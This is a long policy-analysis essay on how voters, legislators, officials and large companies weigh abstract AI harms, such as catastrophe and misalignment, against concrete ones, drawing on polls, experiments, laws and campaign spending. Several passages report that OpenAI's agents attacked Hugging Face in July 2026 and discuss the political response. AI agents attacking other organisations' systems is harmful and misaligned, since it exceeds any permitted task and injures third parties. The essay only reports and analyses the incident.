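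A more basic problem is that the attack happened in July, so the August poll can't show what people thought before it. A proper comparison would use a poll from June or earlier. News of the attack spread slowly, and most people in the Engagious focus groups hadn't heard about it in mid-August, so some of the effect might have appeared only in September. But by then an Anthropic researcher had publicly quit because he feared that AI could wipe out humanity, and AI companies had called for slower development. In the September poll, 69% said they had followed the news about those calls.

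In March, YouGov found that 47% of Americans expected AI to have mostly or entirely negative effects on society. That is higher than the Reuters/Ipsos figure for September, but the two results aren't directly comparable because YouGov asked about future effects and Reuters/Ipsos asked about present ones.

The Reuters/Ipsos question is also a poor measure of fear about loss of control. Someone who already thought in March that AI was harming society, because of jobs or data centres, would have given the same answer in September, even if the attack had terrified her. Someone else might have become more afraid of future systems but still think today's chatbots do more good than harm.

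Other answers in the September poll do show a worried public. Fifty-five percent said slower AI development would be good, 13% said it would be bad, and about three-quarters thought AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm. Without answers to the same questions from before July, these figures don't show how much of the worry came from the attack.

A better study would have interviewed the same people before and after the attack, asking how likely they thought it was that AI would escape human control and how bad that would be. If their estimates of likelihood had risen but their estimates of severity had not, that would suggest that many people had thought the danger unlikely, rather than believing in it but giving it little weight. The study could also have asked whether they had heard of the attack. Those who hadn't would provide a comparison, though an imperfect one, because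 people who follow the news differ from those who don't.

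## What studies of legislators, officials and companies show

Legislators, officials and company executives make most decisions about AI safety rules, and they may weigh harms differently from the public. They hear more from experts, but they also need to win elections or avoid lawsuits. If they neglect abstract harms, the reason could be how they think or the incentives in their jobs.

The main experiment on legislators dates from 2021, and the main survey of local officials dates from 2022 and 2023. Both took place before AI became a campaign issue.

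### An experiment with state legislators

Schiff and Schiff (2023) describe a field experiment in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*. In late 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out, they and an AI think tank emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices to invite them to a webinar. Each office received one of six emails, chosen at random. Each email contained a story, expert information with a fact sheet, or just background on the think tank. It also emphasised either technological competition or ethics.

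Schiff and Schiff recorded which offices clicked on the links and which registered for or attended the webinar. Compared with the background emails, stories increased engagement by 34% and expert information increased it by 28%. Ethics and competition attracted about equal interest. Offices in legislatures with more staff and resources engaged more, as did those in states with less experience of AI legislation.

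These are relative increases, so they may be small in absolute terms. Suppose that 5% of offices engaged with the background emails (an invented figure). Then about 6.4% engaged with expert information and 6.7% with a story. With about 2,430 offices in each group, the 95% margin of error for the difference would be

1.96 × √(0.064 × 0.936 / 2,430 + 0.067 × 0.933 / 2,430) ≈ 0.014

or 1.4 percentage points, several times the gap of 0.3 points. On those figures, stories could be noticeably better or worse than facts at attracting legislators' attention without the experiment detecting it.

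A story also doesn't have to be about a concrete harm. Schiff and Schiff's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) gives two examples. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. The other was about growing competition between the United States and China, and had no victim. The 34% averages over both stories, so it can't show whether an identified victim attracts more interest. If the Williams story had attracted far more interest than the China story, the ethics emails should have done better overall than the competition emails, but they didn't. This is only weak evidence against a large identifiable victim effect among legislators, because a dull fact sheet on ethics could have hidden the difference.

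Opening a link also doesn't show that a legislator would vote for a bill. It takes a second, an assistant may do it, and a legislator who reads about Williams may still think that the police need facial recognition. Zelizer (2018) notes in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* that many theories assume information changes which policies legislators support, but few experiments had tested this directly. He gave randomly chosen state legislators research on proposals pending in their own legislature, which is much closer to a real decision. A similar experiment on AI safety could give some legislators a victim's story and others a risk estimate before they vote on the same bill.

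A Danish experiment suggests that politicians can become interested in a problem without a vivid case. Roman Senninger and Henrik Seeberg invited more than 6,000 political candidates to look at a report prepared for them. They randomly varied whether the report covered public concern, rival parties' attention to an issue, news stories or statistics on the problem. Statistics and public opinion attracted the most interest, according to PoliSciData's *Why Politicians Click*.

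A politician who looks for those two things will find little about AI catastrophe. None has happened, so there are no annual figures, and polls have ranked AI low among the public's priorities. Such a politician could neglect the danger while giving its victims as much weight as the victims of other harms.

### What local officials expected

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys of elected officials from counties, towns and cities. ChatGPT was released between the first survey, in spring 2022 (524 respondents), and the second, a year later (504 respondents).

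Officials predicted how AI would affect 17 aspects of life between 2025 and 2050. In the two surveys combined, 83% expected more surveillance, 69% more misinformation and 59% more political polarisation. Fifty-six percent expected AI to make a war between great powers more likely, compared with 48% who expected it to reduce jobs in their own community. A future war is an abstract harm, so these officials recognised some harms of this kind.

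But the question about war was only about whether the probability would rise, so an increase from 1% to 1.1% would count. About a quarter of respondents said they didn't know. The answers are also expectations, so they bear on p, the probability of harm, not on how much officials would care about it. None of the 17 items covered extinction or loss of control over AI.

Between 2022 and 2023, the share of officials who thought AI's overall effect up to 2100 would be positive fell from 37% to 22%, and the share who thought it would be negative rose from 35% to 55%. Opinions about the distant future can therefore shift quickly without a catastrophe or an identified victim.

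Of the policies in the survey, stricter data privacy rules had the most support (80%), followed by retraining for workers who might lose their jobs to automation (76%) and rules to make AI systems "safe, robust, and fair" (72%). Just over half supported checking hiring software for bias, and 58% rejected a universal basic income. The item on safe systems covers both catastrophic failures and unfair outcomes, so support for it doesn't show which kind of harm officials wanted to prevent.

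Democratic and Republican officials expected similar harms but disagreed more about what to do. In 2023, 84% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans thought the government should regulate AI, up from 75% and 43% the year before. Since both parties expected similar harms, different estimates of how likely the harms are probably don't explain much of the gap. Republicans might give the harms less weight, but a simpler explanation is that they trust government less. An official who distrusts government could accept the withdrawal of a safety rule and still worry about the danger.

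Most of these officials had little reason to think hard about AI policy. Fifty-seven percent thought their local government was unlikely to have to make decisions about it in the next few years, and more than half felt too poorly informed to make them.

State legislators make these decisions, but very few answer surveys. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, invited 7,355 of them to a survey in December 2021 and received 129 responses, less than 2%. They also studied how Idaho, Colorado and Illinois passed early AI laws. Both parties often supported these laws because AI was not yet associated with either party. Advocates could attach a bill to a policy area where the parties had little to disagree about, which Jacobson and colleagues call "subsystem shopping".

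This complicates the usual advice to make AI harms concrete. Williams's wrongful arrest is a concrete harm, but discussing it raises a long-running argument about policing and race. Legislators from both parties might find it easier to support a bill about a future biological attack, even though its supporters can't point to a victim.

### Extinction in the British Parliament

British politicians have discussed extinction from AI more openly since campaigners began briefing them about it. ControlAI, a non-profit that warns about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), started these briefings in September 2024, according to its own account, *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat*. It had no parliamentary contacts at first, and only about three of its staff worked directly on the British campaign, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*.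 The House of Lords later held two debates on superintelligence and extinction.

On 8 January 2026, the Conservative peer Lord Fairfax called the arrival of superintelligence "the most pressing issue facing humanity" in the House of Lords and thanked ControlAI for helping with his speech, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026). A month earlier, the MP who opened a House of Commons debate on AI safety thanked two members of the campaign group PauseAI, according to Westminster Brief's *AI Safety*.

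These speeches show that some politicians will treat an abstract harm as urgent even when they can't point to a victim, but not how common such politicians are. Those who accept a briefing on extinction may already be worried about it, and giving a speech doesn't commit them to supporting a law. Members of the Lords also don't face elections, so they can talk about something voters rank low without risking their seats.

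Older surveys of MPs suggest that many had not studied the subject closely. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) found that 44% were optimistic about AI, but only 23% felt they understood what it would mean for citizens and society. In another YouGov survey for Appraise, reported by DIGIT, 67% of just over 100 MPs were uncomfortable with the spread of AI-generated content and 46% with AI decisions about credit scores and insurance premiums. Neither result allows a comparison with concern about extinction. If a briefing changes the mind of an MP who knew little about AI, it may have raised p rather than w.

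*Governing rapid technological change* (2025) questioned a panel of European policy experts over several rounds, a method known as a Delphi study. Several experts said they worried more about social harms in the near or medium term than about existential risk. Yet the panel's top two emerging issues were AI's physical infrastructure, such as chips and data centres, and the concentration of power in a few large companies. Concentrated power, like existential risk, has no identifiable victim. The experts seem to have prioritised dangers they considered closer or better established, whether or not they were concrete.

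### What politicians write and talk about

Researchers can also measure attention by analysing what politicians say and publish, but the available analyses of US policy don't separate abstract harms from concrete ones. *Is technology governance changing* (2024) tracked economic, geopolitical and ethical framings of AI. A discussion of wrongful arrests and one of human extinction could both count as ethical, so these categories can't show which kind of harm gets more attention.

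The study did find that the public tends to pay attention to AI before federal policymakers do, but the public appeared to influence policymakers only when it discussed AI's economic side. If that is still true, current anger about jobs could affect policy more than equally strong fears about extinction would.

*Looking through a policy window* finds that advocates of AI ethics were remarkably successful at getting their concerns into federal policy debate, but that the government mostly added those concerns to its existing economic and strategic goals. *Setting the Agenda for AI* concludes that experts drive the agenda more than the public does. Concrete social harms can therefore get a lot of attention in documents without changing the government's priorities.

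The argument that extinction risk distracts politicians from present harms has little support so far, according to a step-by-step review in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025). One of its examples is Gavin Newsom, California's governor, who worked on current AI problems while questioning proposals about future ones. But politicians could still deal with present harms while spending less time on them than they otherwise would have. To test this, researchers would have to classify speeches by type of harm and see whether more talk of extinction led to less talk of discrimination or fraud in the following months.

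### Which AI risks large companies acknowledge

Company documents provide more recent evidence and cover many more harms. For *Unmitigated?* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues studied the world's 100 largest listed companies and 100 more drawn at random from the next 900. They examined 539 documents, most collected in early 2026, including an annual report from every company. They used a language model to search for passages acknowledging any of 24 AI risks, and human reviewers checked the results. Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged none of the risks.

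Saeri and colleagues compared the documents with the judgements of 272 experts, who had estimated how likely each risk was to cause severe or catastrophic harm by 2030 if organisations took no additional precautions. Catastrophic harm included more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses.

| Risk | Likelihood of severe or catastrophic harm | Top 100 companies acknowledging it |
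|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 53.9% | 4% |
| Racing at the expense of safety | 53.4% | 0% |
| False information | 51.9% | 16% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 50.0% | 35% |
| Inequality and unemployment | 46.9% | 3% |
| Discrimination | 39.4% | 41% |
| Misalignment (AI acting against human goals) | 39.3% | 2% |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 35.0% | 6% |
| Unequal performance for different groups | 34.9% | 4% |
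| Multi-agent risks (harm from AI systems interacting) | 34.0% | 1% |

Companies did not more often acknowledge the risks that experts considered more likely. Across the full list, the rank correlation between likelihood and acknowledgement was −0.16 (95% confidence interval −0.54 to 0.28). A value of 1 would mean that ranking the risks by how often companies acknowledged them gave exactly the same order as the experts' estimates, and 0 would mean no relationship.

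Experts thought discrimination and misalignment were equally likely to do severe harm, but 41 companies acknowledged discrimination and only two acknowledged misalignment. Likelihood can't explain this gap unless the companies disagree with the experts.

#### Abstractness

Abstractness could explain it, but doesn't fit other rows of the table. A rejected job applicant is easier to picture than an AI system acting against its users' goals. But emotional dependence on a chatbot is also easy to picture, and only six companies acknowledged overreliance, the category that includes it. Only three acknowledged inequality and unemployment, although job losses worry much of the public.

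Thirty-five companies acknowledged the risk of weapons and cyberattacks, a category that includes biological weapons. Many of them seem to have had ordinary hacking in mind. PepsiCo, for example, warned that criminals might use AI to create malware. It could easily be a victim of such an attack, so it has a reason to tell investors.

#### Legal exposure

Discrimination is also an established ground for lawsuits. An AI system that works less well for people with darker skin can hurt them in much the same way as one that discriminates against them, yet only four companies acknowledged unequal performance. Legal exposure might explain the difference, but so might the way companies' statements were classified, because a vague sentence about "bias" would probably count as discrimination.

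The law also affects where companies discuss risks. American companies have to list the main risks to their business in their annual reports, which made up 41% of the documents. A company may therefore describe dangers to itself in detail and leave out dangers it creates for others. It may also have a legal reason to leave these out, since Viscusi's mock jurors punished companies that had analysed a danger before an accident.

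#### Relevance to the business

Companies were more likely to acknowledge a risk if experts considered their industry vulnerable to it. Each additional point on a five-point vulnerability scale was associated with a 7.4 percentage point increase in the chance of acknowledgement. Among the largest companies, 52% of those in finance and insurance acknowledged fraud and scams, compared with 8% in a group that included mining, construction and most manufacturing.

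Relevance also helps explain why so few companies mention misalignment, which has little to do with selling soft drinks, for example. But misalignment is relevant to the 13 developers of general-purpose AI among the top 100, and only two of them acknowledged it. Eleven acknowledged discrimination and four acknowledged dangerous capabilities.

Abstractness and self-interest may each explain part of this remaining gap. Saeri and colleagues think companies report risks to their own finances and neglect risks that harm the public. A developer sounds responsible when it warns about discrimination, but it may frighten investors if it warns them that its AI could act against human goals. None of the 100 largest companies acknowledged that competition leads developers to neglect safety, and a developer could hardly admit this without accusing itself.

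The results leave out OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers, because the sample included only publicly listed companies. Saeri and colleagues also excluded documents about individual AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic publish safety frameworks that deal mainly with catastrophes. The harms a company discusses therefore depend heavily on the type of document, since readers of a safety framework expect to hear about biological weapons and readers of an annual report want to know what could reduce profits.

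### Different attitudes or different incentives

None of this research directly compares politicians or executives with the public on the same AI harms. The evidence suggests that they differ from the public more in their incentives than in their attitude to abstract harms. Local officials expected distant dangers as well as local ones, and some British politicians took up the risk of extinction from AI after campaigners briefed them. Business and legal considerations explain much of what companies acknowledge about AI harms.

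The public and its leaders can still want different policies. A poll in early 2025 found that the British public wanted much stricter AI rules than its government did, according to *Brits Want to Ban ‘Smarter Than Human’ AI* (Perrigo, 2025). But poll respondents don't have to pay for the rules, enforce them or defend them to companies that object.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. If they act early, they may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave people unprotected. The dilemma is worse for an official who wants credit for a decision. Suppose a costly rule removes the danger from the earlier example, a 0.1% chance of 100,000 deaths. In 999 cases out of 1,000, there would have been no accident without the rule. However much weight the official gives to each expected death, she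 will almost certainly have to defend a visible cost without being able to point to anyone the rule saved.

Researchers could separate attitudes from incentives by questioning company risk managers in confidence and comparing their answers with their employers' reports. If managers privately rated misalignment as likely and as harmful as discrimination and gave both equal priority, incentives would best explain their companies' silence about misalignment. If they gave misalignment lower priority despite rating it as equally likely and harmful, and thought their company could do as much about it as about discrimination, they might be discounting it. To study legislators, researchers could give them and their constituents the same vignette, and tell a random half of the legislators that their answers would be public.

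## What votes, laws and campaigns show about political actors

A vote on a bill is better evidence of a politician's priorities than a click on an email, because the vote has consequences and opponents can use it against her. It is also harder to interpret, since she may have several reasons for her vote and mention only the popular ones. In the US Senate in 2025 and the European Union in 2026, legislators seemed to take concrete harms more seriously than abstract ones. But three American states have passed laws on catastrophic risk, and British lawmakers have protested about a broken safety pledge even though the breach had no known victim.

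### The Senate vote on state AI laws

In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to use President Trump's tax and spending bill to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. They later revised this moratorium so that only states that gave up AI regulation could receive certain federal subsidies for broadband or AI infrastructure. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from the bill, according to Brown and O'Brien's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (2025).

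The senators who led the opposition talked about fairly concrete harms and did not mention a catastrophe in the statements cited here. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who co-sponsored the amendment, told the Senate that states were protecting children online and entertainers whose voices or faces AI could copy. The following week, Blackburn (2025), in *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win*, added copyright infringement and AI-generated sexual abuse material. Her Democratic co-sponsor, Maria Cantwell, mentioned robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Another Democrat, Ed Markey, said Congress "will not sell out our kids and local communities", according to The Seattle Medium's *Senate removes AI regulation moratorium*.

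Bereaved parents had also lobbied the senators. Megan Garcia, who sued a chatbot company after her 14-year-old son killed himself, wrote that the moratorium would let companies sell dangerous products without rules or accountability.

But these senators were defending state laws, so they had reason to name the harms that states had already legislated against. Tennessee had a law protecting musicians' voices, and Arkansas had one on sexually explicit AI images of real people. California had not yet passed SB 53, its law on catastrophic risk, so even a senator who was very worried about catastrophe would have had little existing state law to cite.

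These arguments also persuaded fewer senators than the margin suggests. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it once he had lost. Seventeen Republican governors opposed it, and many wanted to protect their states' power to make laws on any subject. The head of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, said that hours before the vote the moratorium had looked as if it might survive.

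A compromise that collapsed on the night of 30 June is more informative than the final vote. The weekend before, Cruz had offered to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt laws that protected children or musicians. Blackburn considered the deal but rejected it, saying there were problems with the language. Cruz claimed it could have "passed easily" with her support. If he was right, most senators would have let Congress block state laws on catastrophic risk as long as children and musicians kept their protection.

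However, Cruz had an interest in saying this, and the Senate never voted on his offer. Critics also doubted that the offer would protect even children. The exempted laws still couldn't place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, and Cantwell said the compromise "does nothing to protect kids or consumers", according to IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*. These accounts contain no evidence that anyone rejected the offer because it left out catastrophes.

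The vote left states free to regulate any kind of AI harm, whatever the senators' motives, and California soon used that freedom to pass SB 53, a law about catastrophes. Arguments about children and musicians therefore helped to protect that law. Trippenbach and colleagues hoped for this kind of benefit when they recommended that campaigners talk about present harms.

### Child safety in later federal proposals

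Trump tried again that December with an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He told his advisers to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state AI laws, but the order forbids them to propose overriding otherwise lawful state laws on child safety. An earlier version circulated by the White House had no such exemption, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Executive Order to Combat State AI Regulation*. The White House may have added it because concerns about child safety had caused so much trouble in the Senate.

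The exemption limits only the proposed law, while the same order set up a Justice Department task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The order also exempts some laws on data centres and on how states buy and use AI, and neither subject has an identifiable victim.

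A bill in the House of Representatives made a similar exception for child safety. In July 2026, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The original bill would stop states from imposing new duties on these developers to disclose risks, hire outside auditors or report incidents, but states could keep their rules protecting minors.

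Obernolte and Trahan's bill would regulate the largest developers at the federal level, so it would move responsibility for catastrophic risk rather than abolish it. The exemption therefore does not by itself show that they cared more about children than about catastrophes. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah who opposes broad federal preemption, favours a similar division, in which states would handle children's safety, deepfakes and fraud while the federal government would handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

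This defence works only if the federal rules are about as strong as the state rules they replace. In June, a safety group complained that a draft by Obernolte and Trahan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Trahan has since proposed letting stricter state laws stand.

### The European Omnibus and the Grok scandal

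The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets extra requirements for "high-risk" systems, which could endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The requirements for stand-alone systems were due to take effect in August 2026. In late 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to make the Act easier for businesses to follow. From the start, businesses expected it to postpone some of the rules, according to *The EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Taylor Wessing.

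Elon Musk's chatbot Grok caused worldwide outrage when it produced sexualised images of real people without their consent, and European legislators began to press for a ban on AI systems that make such images. In March 2026, the European Parliament voted 569 to 45, with 23 abstentions, for a position that combined the ban with a delay for high-risk systems, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The Parliament then made the ban a condition of any deal with the member states, The Next Web's *Brussels strikes deal to thin out AI Act and outlaw nudification apps* reports.

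Negotiators agreed on both measures on 7 May. Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules* also links the ban to Grok. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. The Omnibus became law in July.

This looks like a clear example of legislators giving more weight to concrete harms. Grok's victims were real people, anyone could picture what had happened to them, and it was clear which product was responsible. Nobody can yet name the people the postponed duties would have protected, such as job applicants a faulty system will reject next year.

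The scandal explains the ban much better than it explains the delay. The Commission had already proposed its amendments before the scandal peaked, so attention to one group of victims didn't cause legislators to abandon another. The package also postponed watermarking rules, which help people recognise AI-made images. Legislators who cared only about victims like those in the Grok scandal would have had a reason to keep those rules on schedule.

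The Omnibus also provides little evidence about how political actors weigh extinction. A person whom a high-risk system treats unfairly suffers an ordinary harm, and once it happens she may be able to identify herself as a victim and sue. The comparison is mainly between victims who are already known and victims who are not, the difference Small and Loewenstein studied in their experiments on giving.

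Supporters gave different reasons for the two measures. Arba Kokalari, one of the two members of the European Parliament in charge of the package, said Europe needed to support startups and make it easier to build AI, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. The other, Michael McNamara, told the news agency AFP that AI must never be used "to humiliate, exploit or endanger people", as Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI nudifier apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) reports.

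Taylor Wessing attributes the package to late technical standards, unclear governance and higher compliance costs than expected. The late standards are a reasonable ground for delay, because companies can't easily prepare for a rule before they know how to comply with it. That would be true even if the rule protected a named child. But legislators who cared little about the people at risk could use the same facts as an excuse. This excuse will be much less convincing if they postpone the duties again after the standards are ready.

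### State laws on catastrophic risk

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all address catastrophic risk from AI. Legislators passed them even though no AI catastrophe had happened, which is the strongest evidence that politicians sometimes act without a victim to point to.

The votes don't show what persuaded legislators. One may have supported SB 53 because she feared an engineered virus, another because she distrusted technology companies, and a third because she wanted to protect employees who report problems. Researchers would have to compare the sponsors' statements, committee testimony and floor speeches in all three states to find out whether supporters argued mainly about catastrophes or about nearer harms. If most speeches were about chatbots and teenagers, the laws would be weaker evidence that politicians take abstract harms seriously, but they would still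 show that concern about children can lead to rules against catastrophes.

Fiefia addressed both abstract and concrete harms in a Utah bill, HB 286. Large developers would have had to publish a safety plan and report safety incidents to the state within 15 days. They would also have needed a child protection plan if their chatbots had at least a million monthly users and children were likely to use them.

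The bill passed a state House committee without dissent. But in February 2026, the White House wrote to the leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill died in the Senate, although Fiefia plans to bring it back.

A section on children therefore doesn't guarantee that a bill will survive. Because HB 286 included one, we also can't tell from the House committee's support which kind of harm persuaded its members. The bill's failure didn't obviously hurt Fiefia politically. In June, he beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. Voters may have chosen him for reasons unrelated to AI, but they evidently didn't think a bill on AI safety disqualified him.

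Colorado shows that legislators will roll back rules against more immediate harms as well as rules against catastrophe. Its 2024 AI Act was mainly about discrimination by systems that help decide things like who gets a job. Musk's AI company and the Justice Department both sued over the law. In May 2026, the governor signed a weaker replacement that relies on telling people when such systems are in use. The privacy group EPIC said the new law removes "many important safety and testing requirements".

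### A British protest about a missing report

In August 2025, a cross-party group of 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of violating its safety commitments. Google had released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March without publishing details of its safety testing at the same time. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the campaign group PauseAI published the lawmakers' open letter, which, according to TIME, said the release "sets a dangerous precedent". The signatories included the digital rights campaigner Beeban Kidron and the former defence secretary Des Browne.

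Google had failed to meet its commitment but hadn't changed it, so this was not a rollback. The episode is still the closest political parallel to the public's reaction to a weakened safety policy. A late report on safety tests injures nobody directly. At most, it slightly raises the chance that a danger will go unnoticed, and nobody could name who would suffer.

The letter shows that politicians can object to such a breach, but it is weaker evidence of how strongly they object. The signatories made up about 4% of Parliament, which has 650 MPs and roughly 800 members of the House of Lords. PauseAI's members had emailed their MPs asking them to sign, and signing a letter is much easier than voting for a law that companies oppose.

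The lawmakers may also have been angrier about the broken promise than about the danger. The experiments on audience costs showed that these two reactions are easy to confuse.

### Official responses to the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Congressional and regulatory inquiries followed, and in September the White House reached a voluntary accord with AI companies. The attack may not have caused all of this, because an inquiry that became public afterward could have begun earlier for other reasons. Since the accord is voluntary, a company could later weaken what it agreed to, and the government would have to rely on public embarrassment to prevent another rollback of this kind.

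Legislators were already working on rules for advanced AI before the attack. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act ten days after the attack ended, but they had a draft in June. The later changes to their bill are better evidence that legislators reacted to the attack. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan's new version would expand the reporting of safety incidents and require disclosure and audits when a company uses AI systems to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes by the end of November.

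The requirement to report incidents responds to the kind of event that had just happened. The audits go beyond such events to address AI systems that improve themselves, which have no known victims. If the attack led Trahan to add the audits, a concrete incident made her more concerned about an abstract harm, much as the story of the attack seemed to do for people in the Engagious focus groups. But she announced her revisions on 19 November, two weeks after her party won control of Congress, so she may already have wanted the audits and only then gained the votes for them.

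Also in November, members of both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House. It plans to investigate incidents in which AI systems malfunction or are compromised, and to help Congress respond. More than two dozen of the House's 435 members had joined by the end of the month. The caucus would partly deal with incidents after they happen, which would do little good if the first serious one were a catastrophe.

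### Advertising in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns usually test their messages before broadcasting them, so their advertisements show what professionals think will influence voters. In the November 2026 elections, campaigns mostly focused on harms close to voters' daily lives. Greenwood (2026), in *AI Data Centers Emerge as a Hot Topic for Political Ads*, reports that more than 700 candidates ran digital advertisements about data centres.

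Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for Congress or governor in which campaigns used what it calls "tech accountability" messages. Democratic campaigns used them in 125 races and Republican campaigns in 28, so both parties used them in at least 17. The most common messages blamed technology companies and their data centres for the cost of living, or accused politicians of corrupt dealings with the industry. Mary Peltola, a Democrat running for the Senate in Alaska, said that data centres were pushing up people's bills. Some candidates talked about protecting children or warned about AI's dangers.

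The count can't show how rare advertisements about catastrophe were, because Tech Oversight Project searched for phrases such as "data center", "big tech", "surveillance" and "kids online". An advertisement that warned of engineered viruses or human extinction could easily contain none of them. The group also campaigns against large technology companies and wants Democrats to keep using these messages, so it had a reason to define them broadly.

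#### What the AI industry's money paid for

Much of the money in the AI debate went through super PACs, campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited amounts. The Leading the Future network, which opposes strict regulation, received $125 million from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders. Public First Action, which supports stronger safety rules, has received $40 million from Anthropic.

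Leading the Future and Public First Action's networks both paid for many advertisements that never mentioned AI. Koltai analysed more than 300 online video campaigns in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (2026). Leading the Future's money paid for one that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior" and another that praised a Utah Democrat for fighting MAGA. Public First Action's groups also ran advertisements for and against Trump, depending on the audience. Another advertisement, from the primaries, praised an Oregon Democrat for standing up to drug companies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026).

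The two networks wanted to elect allies, and talking about subjects other than AI may have been the best way to do that. Their silence about AI is therefore weak evidence of how they weigh its harms. It does suggest that neither network thought AI was the best subject for winning these races, even though Anthropic and OpenAI's president have both warned the public about extreme risks.

When Public First Action did talk about AI, it picked familiar subjects. Birnbaum reports in *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety* that the group planned to advertise Blackburn's work on children's online safety and another Republican senator's support for keeping AI chips away from China. Each message also matched the senator's record, so the group may have had few alternatives.

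The Future of Life Institute, which warns about extinction, had more freedom to choose its message because its $8 million campaign didn't have to promote a candidate. According to *'Protect what's human'* (Combs, 2026), it ran advertisements about children, work and human relationships, with an endorsement from Megan Garcia. Months earlier, the institute had organised a petition to prohibit superintelligence. Its staff hadn't stopped worrying about extinction, so their choice of message shows what they expected the public to respond to.

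The industry's side often appealed to an abstract harm, losing a technology race to China. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) describes one of Leading the Future's first advertisements, which promoted its candidate's support for American technology investment in the race to beat China. Leading the Future's non-profit arm, Build American AI, ran a campaign that offered influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting China's progress in AI as a threat to Americans, according to a *WIRED* investigation excerpted by the Tech Oversight Project (2026).

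Campaign professionals paid to spread the fear that China will take the lead in AI, although nobody can name a person who would suffer if it did. They probably chose this message because Americans have heard politicians warn about China for years. Similarly, in message tests, warnings about weapons of mass destruction did better with voters than warnings about some harms that already had victims. Whether an abstract harm persuades voters may depend more on how familiar it is than on how concrete it is.

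#### Whether the advertising worked

Think Big, one of Leading the Future's groups, spent over $8 million against Alex Bores, who had backed AI regulation as a state legislator in New York. He lost his race for Congress and blamed AI "oligarchs", according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. His loss alone doesn't show that the spending defeated him, let alone that voters rejected his views on AI safety.

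The network did worse in November. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*, most of its candidates in competitive races lost, though it gave most of its contributions to candidates who already expected to win. One who lost was Aaron Flint, a Montana Republican who received more than $500,000 in support. Guardrails Alliance, a group critical of AI, spent more than $1 million against him.

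These results don't show that Guardrails Alliance had the better message. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and many Republicans lost whether or not anyone ran AI advertisements in their districts. To measure the effect of its advertisements, a group would have to run them in some of several similar areas, chosen at random. It could also vary whether the advertisements were about electricity bills, children or catastrophe.

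The industry's behaviour may be better evidence that AI had become a liability. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that the super PACs were changing tactics because of opposition from voters in both parties. The two largest networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, but only 5% of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election, according to a summary of Sledge's analysis in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). One of these networks supports safety rules, so something besides the unpopularity of deregulation may have made them cautious.

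In an exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision. This is the best sign so far that AI has become more salient to voters since the Seismic Foundation's 2025 survey. But the question combined AI with data centres, so the figure may partly reflect anger about electricity bills. Voters could also call more than one issue a major factor.

### Lobbying, cost, drafting and existing law

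Lobbying could make political actors appear to discount abstract harms. Many companies will oppose a requirement to test their own products, but few want to defend an app that undresses people in photographs. OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz have lobbied aggressively against state AI safety rules, and critics accused the European Union of giving in to large technology companies, according to The Brussels Times' *EU agrees to water-down AI rules but bans deepfake nude apps*.

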